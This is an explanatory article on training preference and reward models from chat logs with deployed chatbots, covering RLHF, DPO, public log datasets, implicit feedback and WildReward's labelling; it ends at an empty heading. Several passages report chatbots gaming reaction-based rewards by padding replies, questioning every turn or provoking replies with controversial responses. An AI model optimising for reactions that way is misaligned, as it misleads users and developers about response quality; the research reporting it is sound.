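# Learning User Preference Models from Logs of Conversations with Deployed Chatbots

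## What is a user preference model, and what does a chat log record?

A user preference model is a statistical model that predicts how much users, or one particular user, would prefer a chatbot's response in a given conversation. Developers use these models to train chatbots, because a language model that has only learned to continue text has not learned which of its many possible answers people want. Preference models are usually trained on the judgements of paid annotators, but they can also be trained on chat logs. A chat log is the stored record of a conversation between a user and a deployed chatbot, and it sometimes includes clicks, ratings and timestamps. Companies that run chatbots hold huge numbers of these logs, and outside researchers have had a few public collections to work with since 2023.

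In a short example conversation, a user asks a chatbot for a chili recipe that starts from dried kidney beans. The chatbot replies with 900 words, including a history of the dish and a list of things to serve with it. The user writes back that this is too long and asks for just the ingredients and the steps. The chatbot sends a 150-word version. The user clicks the copy button under it and closes the tab.

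The company's log of this exchange would hold the four messages in order, probably with a time for each, the name of the model that answered, and an identifier for the account or browser. If the interface tracks clicks, the log would also record the copying. The rating field would be empty, since the user pressed neither thumb. A thumbs-up would have been explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose through the interface. The complaint and the copying are implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference from ordinary use. The complaint is also a follow-up message, the user's next message after a response. Public research relies heavily on follow-up messages because they are text, and text is what the public collections keep.

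### Preference and reaction

That log does not record what the user wanted. The latent preference is the user's own ranking of the possible responses, whether or not they ever express it. The recorded reaction is what they did. A user might copy the short recipe because they are satisfied with it, or because they want to paste it into a different chatbot to have it repaired. "Too long" could mean too long for anybody, or too long to read on a phone at half past six. A model trained on logs directly learns to predict reactions. Calling it a model of preferences requires a further assumption about how reactions relate to preferences, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that assumption.

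Even a sincere reaction can be a poor guide to the quality of a response. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined follow-up messages in a public collection and found users complaining after the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Those users did prefer an answer, but a developer who treats their complaints as low ratings of the refusals will train the chatbot to refuse less.

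### From comparisons to a reward model

The established way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preference data and use it to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. A user preference model becomes a reward model when developers use it in this last step.

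The data are usually preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that having annotators write ideal answers costs too much at scale.

Getting from choices to scores takes a model of how people choose. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) treats the underlying reward as unobservable and uses the standard bridge to observed choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

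P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two recipes with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring recipe wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1.0, about 88% with a gap of 2.0, and about 95% with a gap of 3.0. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

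Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) summed over all pairs. A pair ranked correctly by a gap of 1.0 adds about 0.31 to the total, while the same pair ranked wrongly by 1.0 adds about 1.31, so mistakes have more influence on training. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot.

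The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish disagreement between users from inconsistency within each user, which matters for anyone interested in individual users. It fits a gap of 1.0 if 73% of people always want the short recipe and 27% always want the long one, and it fits the same gap if everybody wavers and picks the short one 73% of the time. Sun and van der Schaar note that researchers adopted the formula largely on heuristic grounds. Simpler classifiers, which label preferred responses good and rejected ones bad, can preserve the same ordering and often do better when the annotations are noisy.

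Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If a chatbot is the best possible one for some reward, given a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy, that reward can be calculated from the chatbot's own probabilities. Up to a constant that cancels when two responses are compared, r(y) equals β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives to response y and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference copy gives to it. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot until the formula fits the recorded choices. The constant β sets how far the chatbot must move from the reference copy to produce a given reward gap between two responses. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1.0 means that the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen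 by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to the reference copy. In responses hundreds of words long, this change is spread over many words, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Sun and van der Schaar judge that DPO is more stable and needs less tuning, but that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model can beat it if tuned carefully.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says preference training deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. The right length for a recipe is one example.

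### Why developers turn to logs

Annotators work for pay, follow guidelines and mostly judge prompts in isolation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotation captures the opinions and heuristics of people in an unnatural situation, and that its volume grows with the labelling budget, whereas logs grow with use. An annotator who sees the chili request on its own, with two candidate answers, may well prefer the fuller one because they aren't cooking tonight.

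Chat logs can also draw on many more people than annotated datasets do. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 143 people behind the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used set of annotated comparisons. Its own logs came from about 210,000 internet addresses. It is less clear that logs contain more varied prompts. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 conversation contexts from each of several datasets and measured the average distance between them, using a numerical representation of their meaning. Contexts from user logs scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for Anthropic's dataset and 0.848, only slightly lower, for HelpSteer2, another annotated dataset.

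However, annotators can check facts that users often cannot. Suppose the 150-word chili recipe used dried kidney beans, which contain a toxin that only proper boiling destroys, but left out the boiling. A user who asked because they did not know how to make chili would copy it anyway, and the log would look the same as if the recipe were correct. An annotator might miss the omission too, but a developer can instruct and pay annotators to look things up, and has no such control over users.

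Jin and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they wanted to train on users' corrections in mathematics and found no open dataset of real people working with a chatbot on complex reasoning. So they took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which annotators had marked the correctness of each step, and used those marks to simulate users who remark that a certain step seems wrong.

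A log also seldom contains a true preference pair. The long chili recipe answered the request alone, while the short one answered the request plus a complaint. A developer who pairs them assumes that the user would have wanted the short version from the start, which is reasonable here but much less so for a user who changes their mind halfway through. Most follow-up messages also contain no judgement of the previous response, a problem that annotated data mostly avoid.

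### The public collections

Companies rarely release their logs, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Published research therefore relies mostly on a few collections that outsiders assembled.

The most used chat log is WildChat. Its makers gave people who agreed to share their conversations free access to ChatGPT through web applications on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 transcripts in the first full version, from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) relies on WildChat's metadata, which include location, browser request headers and a hashed internet address. Hashing turns the address into a code that hides it but lets researchers link conversations that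 came from it.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares it with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and gives the best available view of what the public data lack. Microsoft could identify users by logins and cookies. WildChat has only hashed IP addresses, and an office may share one address while one person may use several. After removing addresses that looked shared, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses. That is fewer than 1.4 each, so at least six addresses in ten appear only once and provide no history from which to learn a user's preferences. They also found that heavy, proficient users are over-represented. Later months contain many prompts on identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and a script that sends such prompts does not complain about bad answers.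 Because of these templated prompts, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

Zheng and colleagues collected the one million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from April to August 2023, on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or, in the part called Chatbot Arena, to two side by side. The conversations are spread very unevenly across 25 models. Vicuna-13B, an open model, accounts for 490,712 of them, GPT-4 for 7,304 and Claude 2 for 2,241. The visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions. A visitor who asked for a chili recipe may have been testing the model and not planning to cook.

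The site did collect votes, but Zheng and colleagues left them out of the release until their quality could be checked. In one experiment, they trained a small model on 39,000 conversations that users had voted for, all with open models, and a second on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, chosen without regard to votes. The second model scored higher on tests of general knowledge (47.7 against 45.0) and conversation (6.03 against 5.86), but the comparison is less clear because the first had less text to learn from. Still, voting can only identify the best answers that the available models produced. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and having stronger models write new answers. This is a drawback for preference modelling because no user ever reacted to the new answers.

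In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) put existing datasets, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena conversations, into one format and added a browser extension that lets people donate their own chats from several platforms. The collection had over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Because so much of ShareLM is WildChat, a finding that holds in both has not really been tested on two independent datasets. ShareLM also includes Anthropic's annotated set, which is not a log of ordinary use. The extension, the more original part, lets users rate a whole conversation with a thumb, or each response on one supported interface, and delete chats during the 24 hours before upload. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that it had few users.

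Here is what each would keep of the chili conversation.

| | Company's own log | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes | No | If the source dataset has it |
| Link to the user's other chats | Login or cookie | Hashed address | No | Anonymous ID, if available |
| Rating, had the user given one | Yes | No | Votes withheld | Yes, through the extension |
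| Copy click | If the interface tracks it | No | No | No |

Newer collections draw on conversations that users made public through share links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, up to October 2025, and preserves features that other collections strip out, such as citations and the models' displayed reasoning. *sharetrawl*, a dataset that extends ShareChat and grows weekly, had reached 244,484 conversations on nine platforms by September 2026. These collections cover much more recent chatbots than GPT-3.5, but they have a different skew, since people share what is impressive, funny or outrageous, and few would share a request for a chili recipe. They also don't record the copy click, so a user who copied the second recipe and left looks the same as one who gave up.

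## Which signs of preference appear in chat logs, and how often?

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, so most evidence about their preferences comes from what they write next and what they do with the answer. Developers have a usual interpretation for each of these signs, but each also has another possible explanation that has little to do with the quality of the response.

### The signals

Ratings are the most direct sign of preference and one of the rarest. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% and adds that these users often have extreme opinions. Later work cites *DRIFT* for this figure, but the paper did not measure it. A thumbs-down usually means that the response was bad, but a user may also press it because the response correctly told them something unwelcome, such as that the beans they ate last night were undercooked.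 Users may also give a heart, a reaction that Meta has trained on, to reward a kind tone.

Written praise suggests that the response helped, but it can also be politeness, since some people thank a chatbot before they have tried its advice. A complaint suggests that the response failed, though sometimes the user is wrong. In *WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset of WildChat conversations with satisfaction labels, factual problems are a frequent cause of dissatisfaction, while style accounts for only about 7% of it. The mix of complaints may be different for models newer than those in WildChat.

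A correction is more useful than a bare complaint because it describes the fault, but users sometimes correct a chatbot on a requirement they never stated. Jin and colleagues give a real case in which a user asked for a 2,000-word essay, received one of about 9,400 characters, or about 1,500 words, and replied that they had said 2,000-plus words. The user had not asked for more than 2,000 words, but still had reason to complain because the essay was too short.

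Researchers often count a repeated or rephrased request as a sign of dissatisfaction. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user who has received twenty ideas for summer camp themes asks for twenty more. The user may have disliked the first twenty or liked them enough to want more.

When a chatbot works inside a document editor, the log can hold both the text it wrote and the user's edited version. Gao and colleagues, whose work Wang, Li and colleagues summarise, used the differences between the two to infer writers' preferences. But an edit may only add something the chatbot could not have known, such as the name of the aunt a chili recipe came from. Copying text suggests the user found it worth keeping, though a programmer may copy a faulty line just to search the web for the error it produces.

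Conversation length is harder to interpret. A long conversation could come from a novelist happily working on her chapters or from someone who has spent an hour failing to fix a script. The second kind seems common in public logs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, examined 378 coding conversations and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and turned to correcting errors. Jin and colleagues classed 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn as renewed attempts with feedback. However, many users who got what they wanted have left by then, so late messages make the average conversation look worse than it is.

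A user who leaves a conversation may have gotten what they wanted, as Jin and colleagues suggest when they explain why praise is so rare. The user may also have given up or been interrupted. Returning the next day may show approval, or it may only mean that the user's employer pays for just one chatbot. Public collections of chat logs seldom show whether a user came back.

### Mouse movements and gaze

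A website can also record behaviour that users hardly notice. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way people read an answer shows if they like it. They collected 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each topic, a worker had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds. In the main test, workers chose between two chatbots' answers shown side by side. With their consent, the website recorded the pointer's position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second.

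Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data, so the mouse data mattered more. Readers have to scroll through long answers, so the pointer follows their eyes, and they tend to read further into answers they like.

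The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the test data. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. The best result also came from a different type of model. Adding the same 50 features to one of the text-based models raised its accuracy only from 55% to 59%.

The data came from a paid experiment, not a deployment log. Workers had to rate each answer before they could ask another question, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. In ordinary use, someone following a recipe on a phone has no mouse, and may stop reading to tend to the food. A model that relies on these signals also can't score an answer until somebody has read it, which limits its use in training.

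### How a language model labels follow-up messages

The idea of estimating satisfaction from follow-up messages is older than ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) pointed out that satisfaction is hard to estimate from a chatbot's own words and much easier from the user's reply. A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers now use a language model to estimate satisfaction.

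*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sets out five categories of feedback, adapted from earlier research on dialogue errors. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in the remaining 223. The examples below apply the categories to the chili conversation.

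| Category | Example | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I want a chili recipe, only ingredients and steps" | 37 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | "No, I said dried beans" | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Do I soak the beans first?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

This method leaves out a sixth category from the earlier research, in which the user ignores an error and carries on. A labeller could recognise it only by knowing that the response contained an error. The method therefore misses a user who copies a recipe that lacks the boiling step.

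Don-Yehiya and colleagues labeled the rest of the collection by giving Mixtral, an open language model, each conversation along with the five definitions. They prompted the model to name the category and copy the user's exact words. A script then threw away any label whose quotation did not appear in the user's messages.

Identifying and categorizing feedback is hard even for people. A second annotator re-read part of the sample, and the two annotators agreed on which messages contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

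The language model, Mixtral, did much worse. It reported 134 cases, of which 58 matched the hand labels, for a precision of 0.43. Its recall, the share of the 101 real cases it found, was 0.58. Only 38 of those 58 matches also had the right category. Some of the mismatches are debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labelled the second question a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question.

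When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the categories and their definitions and asked Mixtral only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels. Asking it to rate its confidence did not help either, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its labels.

Newer models appear to do better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and judged its positive and negative labels highly accurate after checking a sample of 200 by hand, though they give no figure. But a better model can't remove the ambiguity in the messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers developers' prompts to a coding assistant. Its guidelines label a pasted error message with no comment "cannot judge", but label a new error "unsatisfied" if the assistant's last suggestion directly caused it. The pasted text could be identical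 in both cases, so choosing the right label requires working out where the bug came from. The guidelines also count an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user was unhappy, which is risky with a chatbot that apologises readily.

### Learning the rubric from thumbs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their definitions themselves, whereas SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) has a language model derive them from conversations that users have already rated. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR as a series of prompts. In conversations that ended in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the model first picks out the wording that seems to explain the rating. It then condenses the recurring patterns into separate short rubrics for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Finally,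 it applies the rubrics to new, unrated conversations.

The score is broken down by rubric, so a developer could see that the chili conversation lost points because the user objected to the length. A few thumbs ratings can produce labels for many unrated conversations this way. But the rubrics come from the minority of users who give ratings, and users who never do may express displeasure differently.

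Microsoft tested SPUR on de-identified Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that it beat the other methods, especially when there were few rated examples. The best method based on numerical representations of text scored 57.0 out of 100 on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A reward model of the kind used in RLHF scored 17.8. Microsoft attributes this low score to such models learning from other people's judgements rather than those of the user in the conversation. The cut-off between satisfied and dissatisfied is also somewhat arbitrary, because a reward model's scores are only relative.

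SPUR has performed less well in tests by other researchers. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on three datasets of task-oriented dialogue labeled satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, and all its results fell between 32 and 67 out of 100. SPUR has no neutral category, so the testers had to add one by treating conversations it scored near zero as neutral, which may have reduced its accuracy.

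*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It uses 6,474 responses that 90 users rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and study in Chinese. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.13 for a SPUR-style evaluator and 0.19 for a plain LLM judge (a language model that rates responses in place of a person). The paper's own evaluator, which added a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations, reached 0.36. Reusing one of that user's past scores as the prediction reached 0.33, so much of what can be predicted here may be how generously each person rates.

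Wang, Guo and colleagues defined the task as predicting satisfaction from the conversation up to and including the response, without the user's reply, so these results do not show that follow-up messages are uninformative. The 2019 work had already described this version of the task as hard.

### Why the published rates disagree

Published figures for how often users react in writing appear to conflict. All the figures below come from WildChat except the last, which comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

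| Source | What it counts | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages | 17% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | All user messages | 26.51% (re-attempts with feedback) | 1.25% |
| Jin and colleagues, recalculated | Follow-up messages | 36% | 1.7% |
| *WildFeedback* | Conversations | 12% | 5% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | Multi-turn conversations | 35% with feedback of any kind | At most 4% |

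Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Jin and colleagues divide by all user messages, including the 27.07% that open a conversation and so cannot be reactions to a reply. Feedback appears in 26.51% of all messages, but in 36% of follow-ups, which make up the other 72.93%. Another 4.77% of all messages, or 6.5% of follow-ups, repeat the request without adding feedback.

That correction widens the gap with Peng and colleagues, whose comparable figure is 17%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different definitions. Peng and colleagues' prompt requires strong and explicit evidence, and classes a follow-up question with no clear sign of approval or criticism as neutral. Jin and colleagues' prompt accepts implicit feedback or simply "a revised prompt". It also contains only the user's first request and the current one, so the labelling model has to infer without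 the chatbot's answer whether the user is reacting to anything.

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user who was building a fictional world asked what wearing a hood meant there, got an answer, and then asked how different social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a re-attempt with feedback because it reveals an angle the user cares about. Under the stricter prompt it would be neutral, and the user may have been happy with the first answer.

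Peng and colleagues' hand check allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. About 14% of the neutral messages they inspected were related follow-up questions, which is 11% of all follow-ups. Adding those to the 17% gives 28%, which closes more than half the gap to Jin and colleagues' 36%. The samples also differ, because Peng and colleagues used the later WildChat release, whose many templated prompts would add neutral messages.

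In *WildFeedback*, Wang, Li and colleagues count 10,632 dissatisfied (12%) and 4,478 satisfied (5%) conversations among 88,920, using labels from SPUR. The rate of dissatisfaction should normally be higher per conversation than per message, because one complaint is enough to make a conversation count. Jin and colleagues' figures imply about 2.7 follow-ups per multi-turn conversation. If 17% of follow-ups were negative and fell at random, about 40% of those conversations would contain at least one negative follow-up. Complaints do cluster, but each dissatisfied conversation would need nearly four to fit them all into 12% of conversations. Either SPUR's labels are stricter, or the 88,920 include many conversations with no follow-up at all.

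*WildFeedback* seems to define satisfaction more loosely than praise. If 1% of follow-ups contain praise, at most 2.7% of multi-turn conversations can contain any, yet *WildFeedback* reports satisfaction in 5%. Its rubrics count gratitude, but also users who show curiosity and seem to have learned something.

The 35% feedback rate reported by Don-Yehiya and colleagues counts praise and requests for clarification as well as complaints, and comes from a site where many visitors were testing models. Mixtral's automatic labels gave the same rate, with feedback in 115,312 of 334,319 conversations. This agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because in the hand-checked sample more than half of Mixtral's labels were wrong and it missed 42% of the real cases. False labels and missed cases can offset each other, leaving the total almost unchanged. These errors are harmless in a survey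 of how common feedback is, but they matter a great deal when developers train on the individual labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from such training.

Negative messages outnumber positive ones in all the WildChat counts, by 17 to 1 in Peng and colleagues' sample. That ratio is a poor measure of how many users were satisfied, because users gain something by correcting a chatbot, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, but nothing practical by thanking it.

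Researchers can get more positive examples by broadening the definition of one. For their training data, Peng and colleagues added a category for users who build on an answer with evident interest. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive when these closely resembled a nearby message containing praise. By their figures, positive examples then made up about 29% of the 186,000 labels they kept, compared with 1 in 18 of the non-neutral messages in the first count. Their prompt also allowed the labelling model to resolve unclear cases by judging the quality of the chatbot's answer. Those labels record the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's reaction.

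## How is a model trained to predict users' reactions?

A reward model has to score a response before any user has read it, so it can't use the user's reaction as an input. Developers instead use the reactions in a log as training labels. Given a conversation and a response, the model learns to predict what the user did next. Researchers first tried this on chatbots far weaker than today's, and soon found that a chatbot can get better at drawing out a reaction without becoming better to talk to.

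### Early work on sentiment, laughter and length

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots on a website and stored 14,232 exchanges with users. They calculated a reward from users' replies. It increased with positive sentiment, longer messages, longer conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". The reward also increased when the chatbot matched the meaning of the user's message or asked questions.

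They then trained new chatbots with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each word the chatbot could write next, a network estimates how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. The network learned only from stored exchanges, so nothing corrected it when it overestimated the value of words it had rarely seen. One version asked a question in every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

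Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by penalising drift from the original language model, as developers still do in RLHF. Ninety paid workers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The average total score was 11.9 for the basic version and 14.7 for the best of the versions with the penalty.

With the penalty in place, they trained a separate chatbot on each reward. The one trained on users' sentiment scored highest, at 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for users' upvotes and downvotes. They concluded that votes were too rare to learn from and that sentiment was a more scalable signal.

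Their follow-up work, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives less support to that conclusion. It used about three times as many exchanges. This time the sentiment chatbot scored 14.4 and the votes chatbot 14.5, each with a margin of error of about two points. The best chatbot trained on a single reward scored 15.5, and it was rewarded for not repeating itself, which involves no user reaction. Conversations did not run longer after responses that users had upvoted.

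The original language model, with no reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. In the main comparison, the best trained chatbot scored 12.2. The trained chatbots scored lower partly because they repeated themselves more. They drew more laughter and positive sentiment from people, but people still rated them lower.

### Predicting the next message

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used a simpler method and much more data. Their dataset contained 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They labelled each response 1 or 0 according to a rule about the user's next message. One rule gave a response a 1 if the user replied at all, and another did so only if the reply was at least 20 words long. For each rule, they trained a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability of a 1 from the conversation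 up to and including the response.

BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate responses, a classifier scored them, and BlenderBot sent the highest-scoring one. BlenderBot itself didn't change. This avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but the chatbot has to write 20 responses for every one it sends.

Crowdworkers then compared the chosen responses with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. In the table below, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen response won minus the percentage it lost. The classifiers' accuracy comes from balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 classified whether responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

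| The label is 1 if the next message | Classifier accuracy | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(ordinary BlenderBot)* | | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exists | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| has at least 20 words | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| has at least 5 words | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| has at least 5 words and isn't negative | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
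| has at least 5 words and is positive | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is joyful | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for 20-word replies and for joy were statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing responses that were likely to get any reply brought no improvement and made controversial responses more common. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because provoked users write back. The 20-word rule produced the largest lead but also more unfriendly responses, since people write at length when they are angry as well as when they are interested. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial responses, but it may make a chatbot worse at discussing serious matters, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

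Most of the rules also made the chatbot ask for information more often. With the "not negative" rule, it did so in 60% of responses, up from 32.5%, and more of the questions were off topic.

Some reactions were too hard to predict. A classifier for anger or disgust reached only about 55% accuracy, and Pang and colleagues could not train a useful classifier for the number of turns left in a conversation. They also never tested the new system with users, so its leads reflect crowdworkers' preferences, and it is unknown whether users would have written longer or happier replies.

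Meta has since used similar classifiers in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate classifier for each of several signals, including hearts, thumbs and written feedback, for the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta kept only two, which predict whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will write again within ten minutes. Pang and colleagues had found that a signal similar to the second brought no improvement and led to the most controversial responses. Meta used the two classifiers to help select training examples, but took its main reward from trained annotators because the user signals remained noisy after heavy filtering.

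Pang and colleagues fixed the meaning of each signal in advance. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) instead trains a model to work out whether each signal counts for or against satisfaction with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. During training, the model receives extra reward for correctly interpreting signals whose removal would change the satisfaction estimate.

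### How WildReward gets its labels

Peng and colleagues trained the reward model WildReward on WildChat, using a language model to read the follow-up messages instead of applying rules about length and sentiment. They started from the later WildChat release, kept only English and Chinese conversations of at most 20 turns, and dropped requests that needed images, outside documents or tools. Then gpt-oss-120b sorted the follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, illustrated here with the chili conversation.

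| Level | Example of a follow-up message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "Too long, I only want the ingredients and steps" | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "What should I serve for dessert?" | Removed |
| Positive engagement | "Nice, would it work with lentils?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thanks" | 4 |

The label applies to the response before the message, so the 900-word recipe would get a 2. The 150-word recipe would get no label, because the user copied it and left without writing anything. WildReward doesn't correct for these missing reactions.

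The labelling model had instructions to choose the neutral level when it lacked strong evidence. Peng and colleagues later removed that level, but first they relabelled as positive the neutral messages that came within two turns of a positive one and were close to it in meaning. Suppose the user writes "Great, how long should it simmer?" and then "And how long in a slow cooker?" The second message contains no praise, but the first suggests that the conversation is going well.

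This step added about 12,310 positive labels, raising the total from roughly 42,000 to 55,000. Peng and colleagues checked 20 cases by hand, and 18 supported the idea, but that is a small sample for so many labels. The rule can also mislabel cases where a user asks nearly the same thing twice because the first answer failed, since those two messages are also close in meaning.

The last step dealt with complaints about refusals. For each response with a negative label, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both were true, Peng and colleagues treated the complaint as unjustified and corrected the label. They kept the negative label when the chatbot had refused a harmless request. The step changed about 572 labels.

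The finished dataset has about 186,000 examples, each with the conversation so far, the user's request, the response and a label from 1 to 4.

### Ordinal regression

These labels don't suit the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs two responses to the same prompt. They do have an order, since a 3 is better than a 2. Ordinal regression uses that order by turning each label into a series of yes-or-no questions. With four levels there are three: is the label above 1, above 2 and above 3? The model gives a probability for each, and training minimises

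L = −Σ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where y is the true label and 1(y > k) equals 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. Each term is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The score of a response is then

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the model gives a chili recipe a 0.9 probability of being above level 1, 0.6 of being above level 2 and 0.1 of being above level 3. The recipe's score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. This is the expected label, since the three probabilities imply a 10% chance of a 1, 30% of a 2, 50% of a 3 and 10% of a 4.

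The loss is about 0.72 if the user's reaction is a 3, 1.13 if it is a 2, and 3.32 if it is a 1, so it grows with the distance between the prediction and the label. If the classifier treated the four levels as unrelated categories, the loss would not depend on that distance.

As Peng and colleagues point out, training with ordinal regression doesn't assume equal gaps between the levels. But the score adds the three probabilities with equal weight, so moving a response from rejection to correction raises the score as much as moving it from correction to engagement. Nothing in the data shows that users see these two steps as equal.

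A WildReward score, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, is meant to have the same meaning for every prompt. A developer could therefore reject any response that scores below 2.0, whether it is a recipe or a piece of code.

### How well WildReward works

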